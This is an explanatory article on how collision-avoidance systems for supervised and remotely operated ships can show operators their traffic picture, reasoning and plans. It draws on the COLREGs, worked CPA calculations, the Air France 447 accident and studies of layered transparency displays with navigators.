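# Automation transparency in human-supervised collision avoidance: showing an operator the system's understanding, plan and certainty

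## Collision avoidance at sea and the operator who supervises it

A collision-avoidance system is software that detects the traffic around a ship, judges the risk of collision and proposes or carries out a manoeuvre (a change of course, speed or both). On a conventional ship, an officer on the bridge does this work using radar, an electronic chart, the view through the windows and AIS, the radio system over which ships broadcast their identity, position, course and speed. Where software does it, a human operator normally still supervises and can override the software, either from the bridge or from a remote operations centre, a control room ashore whose staff monitor one or more ships.

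The usual arguments for automating ships are cost, a shortage of seafarers and human error. Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025), in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, repeat an estimate that human error accounts for 89 to 96 per cent of collisions. This estimate leaves out the collisions that people prevented, so it is weak evidence that a ship would be safer without people. Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026), in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, expect human supervision to last for the foreseeable future because perception at sea, ship dynamics and the traffic rules together make planning hard.

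### Ships under supervision in 2026

Few ships work this way so far, and the word "autonomous" covers quite different arrangements.

The clearest case of navigation from shore is Reach Remote 1, an uncrewed 24-metre Norwegian vessel that inspects the seabed and offshore gas infrastructure. Its owner, Reach Subsea, announced in October 2025 that the Norwegian authorities had cleared it to work without a support vessel nearby, in a stock-exchange notice titled *Reach Remote 1* (2025). Massterly, a joint venture of Kongsberg Maritime and Wilhelmsen, navigates the vessel remotely, according to Riviera's *USVs shape the future of subsea surveys*. WorkBoat's *Kongsberg delivers first Reach Remote USV* reported that the plan at delivery was to do this from a centre in Horten, Norway. The UK's Maritime and Coastguard Agency has since accepted the vessel's Norwegian certificate for work in UK waters.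 The agency's announcement, *UK–Norway collaboration enables vital offshore energy operations* (2026), calls the vessel "fully autonomous", but the owner's description of it as operated entirely remotely is probably more accurate.

Cargo shipping has changed more slowly. The electric container ship Yara Birkeland has sailed under human supervision since 2022 (Kasimatis, *What IMO's MASS Code means for remote control and autonomy at sea*). In February 2026 Massterly began a trial in which one technician ashore oversaw it and two other vessels, Marit and Therese, but all three still had bridge teams aboard (Workboat365, *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone*). The chief engineer's job has moved ashore. Krogness, in *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner*, reports that one chief engineer in a remote operations centre now oversees three ships, and that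 the project partners next want approval to move the navigator ashore, then the captain.

Four ships passed government inspection as autonomous vessels in Japan between December 2025 and March 2026: a passenger ferry, two container ships and a ro-ro ship, which carries wheeled cargo. The Nippon Foundation's *World's 1st Simultaneous Monitoring and Support for Multiple Autonomous Vessels* (2026) rates them at "Level 4", a grade borrowed from road vehicles, which means the automation needs no human intervention within a designated area and under certain conditions. Two shore centres monitor the ships, one fixed in Nishinomiya and one on a trailer, according to the nippon.com article *Taking the Lead in Autonomous Navigation*. The survey company Ocean Infinity also oversees several uncrewed vessels at once from an onshore centre, for coastal surveillance in the Middle East, according to its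 own executive, Haagensen (2026), in *Operating Without People at Sea Doesn't Mean Operating Without People*.

In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a safety code for maritime autonomous surface ships, the MASS Code. It applies to cargo ships and has been open to voluntary use since 1 July 2026. A mandatory version should enter into force on 1 January 2032, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026). Under the Code the master keeps overall responsibility for the ship at all times, even when not on board. Kasimatis describes the Code as goal-based and technology-neutral, which leaves designers to work out what the master or an operator ashore needs to see.

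### What the collision regulations require

A ship must obey the international regulations for preventing collisions at sea, the COLREGs, whether or not an operator supervises it. A 2004 notice from the Maritime and Coastguard Agency, *The Merchant Shipping (Distress Signals and Prevention of Collisions) Regulations 1996*, contains the British text. Rule 7 comes first in practice because most of the other duties depend on whether a risk of collision exists. Its best-known test uses the compass bearing of the approaching vessel. The crew must assume there is a risk if that bearing does not appreciably change as the vessel draws nearer, or if they are in doubt.

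Each vessel's duties depend on the geometry of the encounter. In most encounters, one vessel must keep clear (the give-way vessel) and the other must at first hold its course and speed (the stand-on vessel).

- **Head-on** (Rule 14). Two power-driven vessels meet on reciprocal or nearly reciprocal courses. Each turns to starboard (right), so that they pass port side to port side. Neither is the stand-on vessel.
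- **Crossing** (Rule 15). The vessel that has the other on its own starboard side gives way and, if circumstances allow, avoids crossing ahead of the other.
- **Overtaking** (Rule 13). A vessel that comes up on another from more than 22.5 degrees behind its beam, the line straight out to the side, keeps clear. It stays the give-way vessel until it is finally past and clear, however the bearing changes in the meantime.

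Rule 16 requires the give-way vessel to take early and substantial action. Rule 17 lets the stand-on vessel manoeuvre once it becomes apparent that the other is not giving way, and requires it to act when the give-way vessel alone can no longer prevent the collision. Under Rule 8, any avoiding action should be taken in ample time, be large enough for the other vessel to notice by eye or on radar, and result in passing at a safe distance. A series of small alterations is bad practice because the other vessel may not notice them.

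These encounter rules apply only to vessels in sight of one another, meaning visible by eye. Even a firm radar contact in fog does not count as being in sight, and a separate rule applies in that case.

The regulations do not specify how many miles make a safe distance, how many minutes are ample time or how many degrees make a turn substantial. The only exact figure in the three encounter rules is the 22.5 degrees. Rule 2 also allows a vessel to depart from the rules when immediate danger makes this necessary. The designers of a collision-avoidance system have to choose the missing numbers, and an experienced operator may well have chosen different ones.

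### The closest point of approach

Navigators measure the danger of an encounter with two quantities. The closest point of approach (CPA) is the smallest distance there will be between two vessels if both keep their course and speed. The time to the closest point of approach (TCPA) is how long they will take to reach that point.

For two ships on constant courses and speeds, both follow from a little vector arithmetic. Let **r** be the position of the other vessel relative to own ship (the ship that carries the system), and **v** its velocity minus own ship's velocity. After a time t the other vessel lies at **r** + t**v** as seen from own ship. The square of the distance is then |**r**|² + 2t(**r** · **v**) + t²|**v**|², which is smallest where its derivative with respect to t is zero. That gives:

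TCPA = −(**r** · **v**) / |**v**|²

CPA = |**r** + TCPA × **v**|

A negative TCPA means that the vessels have already passed their closest point. If **v** is zero, the vessels have the same course and speed, so the distance between them stays constant and TCPA is undefined.

Now take one encounter, in clear weather, between two power-driven vessels. Own ship steers north at 12 knots (nautical miles per hour). The other vessel is 4.0 nautical miles east and 4.3 north of it, and steers west at 12 knots. With east as the first coordinate and north as the second:

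- **r** = (4.0, 4.3)
- **v** = (−12, 0) − (0, 12) = (−12, −12)
- **r** · **v** = −48.0 − 51.6 = −99.6, and |**v**|² = 288
- TCPA = 99.6 / 288 = 0.346 hours, or about 21 minutes
- relative position at that moment = (4.0 − 4.15, 4.3 − 4.15) = (−0.15, 0.15)
- CPA = √(0.15² + 0.15²) = 0.21 nautical miles, roughly 390 metres

The bearing test also indicates a risk of collision. The other vessel starts on a bearing of 043 degrees at 5.9 miles. Ten minutes later it is at 3.0 miles and its bearing has changed by only two degrees. It is on own ship's starboard side, so under Rule 15 own ship must give way and the other vessel should hold its course and speed.

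Suppose own ship turns 30 degrees to starboard and keeps its speed. Its velocity becomes (12 sin 30°, 12 cos 30°) = (6, 10.39), and the rest follows as before:

- **v** = (−12, 0) − (6, 10.39) = (−18, −10.39)
- **r** · **v** = −72.0 − 44.7 = −116.7, and |**v**|² = 432
- TCPA = 116.7 / 432 = 0.270 hours, or about 16 minutes
- relative position at that moment = (−0.86, 1.49)
- CPA = 1.72 nautical miles

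The same steps give the figures for two other manoeuvres, slowing to 6 knots and turning 30 degrees to port (left).

| Own ship's action | CPA (nautical miles) | TCPA (minutes) | Own ship passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds course and speed | 0.21 | 21 | just astern of the other vessel |
| Turns 30° to starboard | 1.72 | 16 | astern |
| Slows to 6 knots | 2.06 | 25 | astern |
| Turns 30° to port | 1.31 | 29 | ahead |

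All of these assume that the ship changes course instantly. A real ship takes time to settle on a new course, so the distances would be somewhat smaller.

### From detection to manoeuvre

A collision-avoidance system goes through five steps to reach a manoeuvre, and then goes through them again every few seconds.

The system first *detects* other vessels by merging data from radar, AIS, cameras and sometimes lidar (laser ranging) into a list with each vessel's position, course and speed. Next it *classifies* the encounter under the COLREGs, here as a crossing in which own ship gives way. It then *predicts* where the other vessels will go. The simplest prediction, used in the calculation above, assumes that every vessel keeps its course and speed, so it fails as soon as one turns.

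The fourth step is to *choose*. Jose and colleagues work with a widely used planner that tests a set of candidate manoeuvres, each one a fixed change to the course and speed that the autopilot would otherwise follow. The software simulates own ship's path for every candidate and gives the path a cost:

total cost = collision risk + breach of the COLREGs + departure from the planned course and speed + change from the previous command

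The planner splits some of these terms further, making seven in all, and chooses the candidate with the lowest total. The last step is to *act*, by passing the new course and speed to the autopilot. In the version that Jose and colleagues used, own ship follows the chosen path for five seconds before the planner plans again, so the proposal can in principle change while someone is still reading it. The penalty for changing the previous command makes this less likely.

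The table shows why the choice needs several terms. By CPA alone, slowing down would rank first, and the port turn would be a reasonable third choice, with six times the CPA of doing nothing. But the port turn takes own ship across the other vessel's bow, which the give-way vessel should avoid under Rule 15. The choice between the starboard turn and slowing down depends on how heavily the designer weights lost time, departure from the route and extra distance from the other vessel. This example assumes that the system proposes the starboard turn.

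### The operator's task

In the setup Jose and colleagues study, the system alerts the operator when an encounter begins and proposes a manoeuvre. The operator either approves it or takes control of the ship. Zhang and colleagues call this remote supervision, as opposed to remote control, in which the operator steers the ship in real time. They also distinguish supervisors who follow the incoming information and decide for themselves whether to step in from those who stand by until the system asks for help.

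The second kind has the harder start. Krogness describes a Norwegian demonstration of fleet supervision, held in the Oslofjord in late May 2026, in which the shore crew's screens show only the most critical information during normal operation so that one crew can monitor several ships. When a ship runs into difficulty, the system alerts the crew and the screens switch to a full view of that ship. If several ships need help at once, another shore crew takes over some of them. An operator may therefore come to the crossing encounter knowing almost nothing about it, with at most 21 minutes to learn. The operator might also not answer at all, so the system needs a minimum-risk manoeuvre in reserve, an action that brings the ship to the safest state it can reach without help.

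Shipping Telegraph's *IMO adopts first ever global code for autonomous ships* (2026) reports that, under the MASS Code, crew who manage an autonomous ship, aboard or ashore, should be able to interpret the system's outputs, verify the decisions it initiates, and intervene or override it if required. Verification is the hardest of these tasks because the operator needs an independent understanding of the traffic.

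Human-factors researchers divide situation awareness, an operator's grasp of what is happening, into three levels. Level 1 is perceiving what is present, such as a vessel at 5.9 miles on the starboard bow, steering west at 12 knots. Level 2 is understanding what it means, in this case that the ships are crossing, there is a risk of collision and own ship must give way. Level 3 is projecting what will happen, here that the two ships will pass 0.21 miles apart in 21 minutes on their present courses. The levels build on one another, so an operator who has the other vessel's course wrong will usually get the rule and the projection wrong too.

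A supervisor needs all this for the traffic and, as Jose and colleagues point out, for the software. Automation transparency is meant to provide the latter. Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2023), in *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance*, define transparency as disclosing what the system is doing, why, and what it will do next. Jose and colleagues use "transparency" only for what the system perceives and does, and "explainability" for the objectives behind its choice. Van de Merwe and colleagues' wider definition covers both, and an operator needs both to decide whether to accept a manoeuvre. Some designs add a certainty index, a number or grade beside the plan that shows the system's level of confidence in it.

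In the crossing example, a display with no transparency might show only the new course, 030 degrees, and a button to accept it. The course is good, but the operator would see much the same proposal if a faulty heading estimate had led the software to classify the encounter as head-on, because Rule 14 also prescribes a turn to starboard. The software might then predict a matching turn by the other vessel, which has a duty to hold its course as the stand-on vessel in a crossing.

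## Why the system should show how it understands the situation

An operator who accepts the turn in that case has approved a good manoeuvre for a bad reason. The operator won't notice the mistake until the other vessel fails to make its predicted turn, when there is less room to correct it.

### A sensible plan on a wrong reading

A vessel the software has missed is more dangerous than one it has misclassified. Suppose that in the crossing encounter there is also a small fishing boat, stopped two miles from own ship on a bearing of 030 degrees, which the software has not detected. Own ship will pass the boat a mile off if it holds its course north, but if it turns to 030 degrees it will head straight for the boat and reach it in ten minutes. The turn is still a good response to the vessels on the software's list, so an operator who sees only the new course has no reason to refuse it. An operator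 who sees the list can compare it with the radar and the camera picture, and may notice that a boat is missing.

An operator can check the system's understanding of the situation but not its planning. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on industrial control rooms, Bainbridge (1983) points out that a computer may decide faster than a person and take more factors into account. The person then cannot verify in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge calls this an impossible task, since the designers often installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough. An officer on the bridge will not redo the planner's seven-term sum for every candidate manoeuvre, but can look at the radar and see whether a ship is there and whether it is moving west.

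Showing the plan alone may also bias the operator's own judgement. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (Endsley, 2023) reports that people tend to anchor on a system's recommendation and only then gather information to agree or disagree with it. An operator who has already read "030 degrees" may search the radar for reasons to steer that course. The finding is about decision aids in general and doesn't come from a test on ships' officers, but it is a good reason to show the system's reading of the traffic beside the plan, or ahead of it.

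### How reliable automation weakens its supervisor

The discussion so far has assumed an operator who is awake, attentive and looking at the right ship. Bainbridge's best-known argument is that automation makes such operators rare. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator with an arbitrary collection of other tasks and little support for doing them.

One of those tasks is monitoring. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little was happening. An automatic alarm is therefore needed, but somebody then has to notice if the alarm fails. Making the operator keep a log does not solve this, because people can write numbers down without noticing what they are.

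The other task is taking over, usually when something has already gone wrong. The operator then needs more skill than usual and a lighter workload. But skills fade without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent months monitoring may now be inexperienced. Automation can also hide the start of a problem by correcting for it. For example, an autopilot that applies more and more rudder to hold a course might conceal a steering fault until the rudder reaches its limit.

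Even a skilled operator needs time to understand a situation. Bainbridge notes that operators who ran plants by hand might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. The whole crossing encounter lasts 21 minutes, and time spent catching up reduces the passing distance. If own ship makes its 30-degree starboard turn at once, it passes 1.72 nautical miles from the other vessel. If it holds its course for ten minutes while the operator studies the traffic, the same turn reduces that distance to 0.99 nautical miles, and after fifteen minutes to 0.63.

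Mica Endsley, the human-factors researcher behind the three levels of situation awareness, calls the general problem the automation conundrum. As designers add automation and make it more reliable and robust, its supervisors become less aware of the situation and less able to take over manually (*From Here to Autonomy*, 2017). Researchers describe such supervisors as "out of the loop". *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction* (Endsley, 2018) explains that they are slow to detect a problem and then slow to understand it.

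The evidence for the conundrum comes mainly from aviation and laboratory studies. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* cites a count of 26 automation-related accidents at major airlines between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots had serious trouble understanding what the automation was doing. Like the figures on human error at sea, this count leaves out accidents that were avoided. According to the same paper, automation can improve routine performance while making rare failures worse, so the conundrum is not a case against automating ships. The paper also cites a meta-analysis of 37 studies in which people's ratings of their own situation awareness correlated very poorly with objective measures. An operator who has lost track of the situation may therefore feel well informed, and so may not look for the missing information.

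The evidence from shipping is less direct. Zhang and colleagues conclude that unsafe actions by operators of autonomous ships are concentrated in handovers and emergencies. This fits the pattern, but they base it on a map of how control passes between ship and shore rather than on accident records.

Operators will therefore still need to see what the software has detected, even as detection improves. An operator who has to help the system once a month gets less practice, and has less reason to watch, than one who has to help every hour.

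### Air France 447

The loss of Air France flight 447 shows how badly a handover can go when the people taking over have no usable account of the situation. The Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009 when it crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 216 passengers and 12 crew. French investigators recovered the flight recorders two years later and reconstructed the flight's last minutes almost second by second.

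The captain left the cockpit to rest at about 02:02, with two co-pilots in charge. Eight minutes later, ice crystals probably blocked the pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The speed readings became wrong, and the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust control.

The aircraft's computers had detected that the speed measurements were inconsistent, but the screens showed the pilots only the consequences. The autopilot and automatic thrust were off, and the flight controls had changed to a mode with fewer protections. No message indicated that the computers had rejected the airspeed data. One message gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which could lead a crew to worry about flying too fast when the danger was flying too slowly.

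The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed and lost speed. A continuous warning of a stall (a loss of lift) began 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected and sounded for 54 seconds. Neither pilot mentioned it. The captain returned at about the time it stopped. He had not seen how the problem began, and his colleagues could tell him only that they had lost control and tried everything. He did not identify the stall either. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

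One instrument in that cockpit, the flight director, worked much like a collision-avoidance display that shows only a plan. It is a pair of bars on the pilot's main screen that show how to steer but not why. The bars disappeared when the speed readings failed and later came back by themselves, now set for a climb of 1,400 feet per minute. To follow them, the pilot had to raise the nose of an aircraft that was about to stall. The investigators thought that the bars had probably influenced him, and that their return had made them look trustworthy.

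The displays were only part of the cause. The pilot's control inputs were excessive, the crew lacked practical training in flying by hand at high altitude, and they did not apply the procedure for unreliable airspeed. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* quotes the investigators' conclusion that confusion and failing teamwork reinforced each other, ending in a "total loss of cognitive control of the situation". But almost all the crews who had heard a stall warning in similar earlier incidents had also thought it irrelevant, so it would be unfair to blame only these pilots. The comparison with ships is also imperfect, because an encounter between ships develops over minutes rather than seconds. Still, the accident shows that listing the functions that have stopped working does not adequately explain what is wrong.

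### Porathe's display for an operator called in late

In *Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships*, Porathe (2021), a researcher at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, uses the same accident as a warning for remote operations centres, though the paper misprints the flight number as 477 in places. Porathe imagines an operator who looks after several ships (an earlier research project, MUNIN, had planned for up to six) and is busy with one when another raises an alarm. A "quickly getting into the loop" display then opens, with three objectives.

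The display should first give a *tactical update*, a view of the present situation that the operator can take in at a glance. Porathe intends it for decisions that must be made within one to ten minutes. The operator should never have to make a split-second decision, so the system must handle those cases alone.

The system should also show how it understands the situation and what it intends to do, so that the operator can judge whether it has got the situation right. It can begin its preferred manoeuvre without waiting for an answer, and the operator can overrule it. Porathe proposes this in response to Air France 447, where the automation handed control to pilots who were not ready for it. The approach also makes sense in the crossing encounter, where holding the old course for ten minutes while the operator thinks would reduce the passing distance by 0.7 miles. It requires the system to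 have a plan at all times, which Porathe concedes will never be fully possible.

Finally, the display should supply *tools for intervention*, simple ways to override the system. Porathe's example is a proposed control panel for a small uncrewed passenger ferry in Trondheim. One column lists the steps the ferry is carrying out, with the time left for each (39 seconds until docking begins, in the sketch). Another column offers emergency actions, such as stopping and holding position, or stopping and drifting to help someone who has fallen overboard. Porathe also sketches a display of alternative manoeuvres and a countdown to when the system acts without the operator.

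For the crossing encounter, the tactical update would give the other vessel's position, course and CPA. The display would show the system's classification, "crossing", and the intended turn to 030 degrees beside this information. If the software had misclassified the encounter, the display would show "head-on" instead, and the operator could dispute it, because a vessel 43 degrees off the bow and moving west across the radar screen is plainly not meeting own ship head-on.

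Porathe also proposes that the remote operations centre run an exact copy of the ship's decision software, fed with the same data, in case the link to the ship fails. If it does, the copy would keep simulating what the ship is probably doing. Porathe expects the simulation to become outdated quickly and intends it only for short interruptions. The screen should make very clear that it shows a prediction, or the operator could keep trusting it after the real situation has changed.

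The paper reports no user testing of these ideas. Porathe describes the work as desktop research and explains that pandemic restrictions ruled out focus groups and interviews with the display's intended users. The three objectives are a reasonable specification, but the paper offers no evidence that a display built to them would bring an operator up to date in time.

### Transparency and explanation

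Porathe's display mostly offers transparency in the narrow sense that Jose and colleagues use, without the reasons for choosing, for example, a starboard turn over slowing down.

The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by an American expert committee, separates transparency from explanation by timing. It uses "display transparency" for a real-time understanding of the system's actions, and "explainability" for backward-looking information about the logic behind them. The committee thinks that when time is short, decisions depend mainly on the live display. Explanations improve the operator's mental model, a general understanding of how the system works, which helps with later decisions. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* agrees, arguing that people making real-time decisions cannot stop to study complex explanations.

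Ships fall somewhere in between. An operator with 21 minutes has time to read some reasons, but not an explanation of seven cost terms. A short reason such as "crossing, other vessel to starboard, own ship gives way" belongs on the live display because it also shows how the system has interpreted the traffic. The detailed comparison between turning and slowing down can wait until the operator asks for it, or until training.

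The National Academies committee cites studies in which explanations increased people's trust in a system even when they contained no meaningful new information, which risks over-reliance. This is another reason to be selective about what the display shows. A useful test for any line is whether it would look different if the system were wrong. "Turning to starboard to comply with the COLREGs" fails because it would appear whether the system classified the encounter correctly or mistook it for head-on. "Crossing: other vessel expected to hold course" passes because it would not appear if the system had made that mistake.

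### Objections and replies

Porathe points out that if the system does not detect a problem, there will be no warning, and a display that opens on an alarm will not appear. The undetected fishing boat is an example. The Norwegian fleet-supervision screens described earlier also look vulnerable to this, because they stay sparse until an alert.

A separate alarm that does not depend on the collision-avoidance software, such as the radar's own, is a better reply to this objection than keeping the picture of detected vessels open all the time. Bainbridge's half-hour limit suggests that nobody will watch the picture closely for a whole shift, and Bainbridge was prepared to accept "alarms on alarms" where an operator must notice a rare event quickly. A separate alarm could catch a boat that the radar has detected and the software has wrongly discarded, but not one that no sensor has picked up.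 Slides by van de Merwe (2023), in *Teaming with automation in future maritime systems*, leave open whether the operator should detect that a system is outside the conditions it was designed for or the system should report this itself. A system that cannot detect when it is outside those conditions cannot report it, so the objection is only partly answered.

The system also selects what the operator sees, so a wrong diagnosis can put the wrong information on the display. If the system mistakes a fishing fleet for a sensor fault, it will show sensor readings first while the ship approaches the fleet. Porathe accepts that the operator would lose time. The remedy is to keep part of the display independent of the diagnosis. Bainbridge mentions a suggestion from process control to wire the main instruments directly and use software displays only for the detail. The equivalent at sea would be to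 show the plain radar and camera pictures, always in the same place, next to the system's version of the traffic. This would also give the operator the independent view needed to catch a wrong diagnosis.

Adding information can also cause problems. Van de Merwe lists the risk that transparency information gets "lost in the noise", or that designers fail to integrate it with the rest of the display. On Air France 447, the fault messages replaced one another so quickly that they added to the confusion. The National Academies committee found mixed results on workload. Several studies reported no increase from greater transparency, at least one reported an increase when a system displayed its uncertainty, and too much information sometimes had a negative effect. Porathe's rule of showing everything necessary and nothing more is sensible, but it does not specify what is necessary. Designers have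 to work that out for collision avoidance, usually by arranging the information in layers, and then test the result on navigators.

The last objection is that insight achieves little without the means to act on it. Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight*, distinguish an overseer's knowledge of the system from the power to intervene in it, and argue that oversight needs both. Porathe's tools for intervention are meant to give the operator that power, but they only help if there is still time to use them. Saghafian and colleagues cite research on automated cars in which people often needed about 27 seconds to recover from another task before they could take over. A ship's operator has longer than a driver, but also has more to take in, and a ship responds slowly to the helm. However good the display is, an operator who discovers the unseen fishing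 boat nine minutes after the turn to 030 degrees has only one minute and 0.2 miles left.

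## Showing the system's understanding and plan in layers

Van de Merwe's doctoral research at the University of South-Eastern Norway and DNV, a company that writes technical rules for ships, is the fullest attempt to decide what a collision-avoidance display should contain. It divides the information into layers, so an operator with little time can read one layer and skip the others.

### From a task analysis to layers

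The thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, began with a goal-directed task analysis, which identifies the decisions a person's goal requires and the information each decision depends on. Van de Merwe observed and interviewed 11 navigators at work and drew on the COLREGs. According to van de Merwe's slides, the analysis first covered ordinary collision avoidance as a baseline, then the supervision of a system that does the same job. Experts checked the results in workshops.

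In the crossing encounter, the goal is to pass the other vessel safely, and one of the decisions is whether own ship must give way. A navigator needs the other vessel's bearing, heading and type to decide this. A supervisor also needs to know which of these facts the software used and what it concluded from them. The analysis therefore found that supervisors need to see how the system processes information.

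The result was a long list of information in no particular order. Van de Merwe and colleagues thought that showing all of it at once would overload the operator, and that showing isolated items would not explain the system's reasoning. They sorted the list with a four-stage model of information processing that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000 to help designers decide which parts of a task to automate:

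- *Acquire information*: the objects the system has detected.
- *Analyse it*: the risk that these objects pose.
- *Select a decision*: the actions the system plans.
- *Act*: the execution of those actions.

These stages match the five steps from detection to manoeuvre, except that classifying the encounter and predicting the traffic both fall under analysis.

Van de Merwe and colleagues start the display with the decision and work backwards, rather than presenting the stages in that order. They argue that a supervisor first wants to know whether the system can avoid the collision, which the planned manoeuvre shows. A supervisor who wants to know why the system chose that manoeuvre can go back to the analysis, and then to the inputs. The last stage has no layer because the system only executes its decision there and processes no further information.

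The argument for showing the plan first is plausible, but they did not test this order against any other. It also conflicts with the finding that people anchor on a recommendation once they have read it. An operator who stops after the first layer sees the plan but none of the reasoning behind it.

### Three overlays on the radar picture

Van de Merwe and colleagues drew the layers on a radar picture in which own ship, at the centre, meets another ship head-on. Each new layer adds to the previous ones.

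**The decision layer** shows own ship's planned track for the next 18 minutes, in three six-minute steps. The letters "GW" mean that the plan is for own ship to give way, and a side panel lists the current and next actions, including speed. In the example, the operator can see that the system is about to turn 12 degrees to starboard. An experienced officer might use this layer alone to object that 12 degrees is too small a turn for the other ship to notice. Van de Merwe and colleagues propose this layer as the minimum that a supervisor needs.

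**The analysis layer** ranks the other ships by risk. Ships the system expects to pass too close appear in red, and ships that matter only during the avoiding manoeuvre appear in orange. Short labels give the type of encounter ("HO" for head-on) and the type of ship ("MV" for motor vessel). An indicator around own ship marks where it has room to manoeuvre within the next six minutes' travel. Tables beside the radar picture give more data on the ships and list the factors the system considered in choosing a safe speed.

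**The input layer** puts a green circle around every object the system has detected, gives a first classification of each, and shows the status of the sensors.

None of the overlays shows the manoeuvres that the planner rejected, which are the subject of the contrastive explanations that Jose and colleagues study.

Two licensed navigators, with an average of 12 years' experience, reviewed the overlays in a workshop. They talked through what they saw in five traffic situations, including one in which own ship avoided a crossing vessel by changing speed alone. The researchers asked them how they thought the system would solve each conflict, rather than how they would solve it themselves. Two reviewers can spot a confusing symbol, but their approval is weak evidence that other navigators would understand the display.

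### The layers in the crossing encounter

At 12 knots, own ship covers 1.2 nautical miles in six minutes, so its track for the next 18 minutes would be 3.6 miles long. The decision layer would show this track along the new course of 030 degrees, with "GW" beside it and the speed unchanged. The two ships are closest 16 minutes after the turn, just before the track ends. If the system had slowed the ship to 6 knots instead, they would be closest after 25 minutes, and the track would end too early to show the passing.

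The analysis layer would show the other vessel in red, labelled as a motor vessel on a crossing course, with a CPA of 0.21 miles and a TCPA of 21 minutes in the table. The input layer would circle the vessel in green and add its measured position and heading, along with the state of the radar, AIS and cameras.

The layers differ most in the errors they can reveal. The table compares a correct reading with two mistakes described earlier, where the software either wrongly classifies the encounter as head-on or misses a stopped fishing boat two miles away on a bearing of 030 degrees.

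| Layer | Correct reading | Encounter misread as head-on | Fishing boat missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Track along 030°, "GW", 12 knots | No visible difference | Track runs across the boat's radar echo |
| Analysis | Other vessel in red, labelled as crossing | Labelled as head-on | No visible difference |
| Input | Other vessel circled, heading west | Wrong heading in the vessel's data | Boat's echo has no circle |

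The operator cannot detect the misread encounter from the decision layer. In van de Merwe and colleagues' example, "GW" appears in a head-on meeting, so the operator would see the same letters whether or not the system had read the encounter correctly. Moving the encounter label into the minimum layer would solve this and add only two letters to that layer.

The same layer is more helpful with the fishing boat because the planned track is drawn over the radar picture. An operator may notice that the track crosses an echo two miles ahead that the software has ignored. This works only if the radar detects the boat and the display keeps the raw echoes, but it is a good reason to show the plan on the radar picture instead of on a separate screen.

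### The SAT model

Many experiments outside shipping divide the information differently. They use the situation-awareness-based agent transparency model, or SAT, which Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, developed at the US Army Research Laboratory for people working with robots and uncrewed vehicles. An "agent" here is any system that acts with some independence. The model has three levels:

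1. The agent's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions.
2. Its reasoning, including the constraints it considered.
3. Its projection of what will happen, including the chance of success or failure and any uncertainty.

In the crossing encounter, level 1 would be "on course 000 at 12 knots, giving way, turning to 030". Level 2 would add that the other vessel is crossing from starboard and that own ship should avoid passing ahead of it. Level 3 would add the forecast that own ship will pass astern at 1.72 miles in 16 minutes, and indicate how certain that forecast is.

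SAT's numbered levels are easy to confuse with Endsley's three levels of situation awareness, on which Chen and colleagues based the model. Endsley's levels describe what the operator knows about the situation, while SAT's describe what the display shows about the agent. Endsley's levels also build on one another, whereas Chen and colleagues think an operator may not need all of SAT's. They suggest that the proposed action and its projected outcome may be enough when time is short.

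That shortcut is risky on a ship because the operator skips the level that would show that the software has misread the encounter. "Turning to 030, will pass at 1.7 miles" takes a second to read and sounds reassuring. But if the software has misread the encounter, its forecast is based on the same mistake and will still look good.

The SAT levels and the Norwegian layers both cover the plan and the reasoning behind it, but each omits something the other includes. Van de Merwe and colleagues' planned track shows where own ship will go, but not how far off it is expected to pass or how likely the plan is to fail. SAT has no obvious place for the system's inputs, unless the designer counts a failed camera as part of the agent's current state. A ship's display probably needs both the forecasts and the inputs. Whether it should also show uncertainty is a separate question, which experiments such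 as *Transparent systems, opaque results* have examined with a simplified ship-collision task.

Chen and colleagues also say that a transparent display should lead the operator to accept the system's plan when it is right and correct it when it is wrong. Rejecting a good plan, accepting a bad one and replacing a bad plan with another bad one are all failures. This standard is demanding because it judges the operator's decisions, which can be poor even when the operator understands the display perfectly. Chen and colleagues do not expect the display to increase trust, because one that reveals an unreliable system ought to reduce it.

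*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (2016) was an early test of the model in which participants managed several uncrewed vehicles with the help of an agent. Their performance and trust rose with the level of transparency, but their workload and response time did not.

### The experiment with 34 navigators

For the test by Van de Merwe and colleagues, a navy-certified navigator built 70 traffic situations in a desktop simulator. The situations covered crossing, head-on and overtaking encounters, open water and land, light and heavy traffic, and cases with no risk of collision. Own ship could turn in any direction in the simpler situations, while obstacles ruled out some manoeuvres in the complex ones. Two other navigators then spent a day and a half identifying the encounters and rating how realistic they were, and the researchers revised the situations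 in response.

In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Task Performance*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024) asked 34 navigators to interpret what a collision-avoidance system showed them. The experiment used 16 situations at two levels of complexity. It also used four levels of transparency, which varied how much the navigators saw of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and inputs.

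Greater transparency improved the navigators' situation awareness without increasing their mental workload. But they took longer to understand the system's decisions and plans when the display also showed the reasoning behind them.

Complex traffic reduced awareness, increased workload and slowed comprehension at every level of transparency, except that transparency cancelled out the effect of complexity on level 2 awareness, which is understanding what the situation means. This is the best evidence for the analysis layer, because telling a crossing from a head-on encounter requires level 2 awareness.

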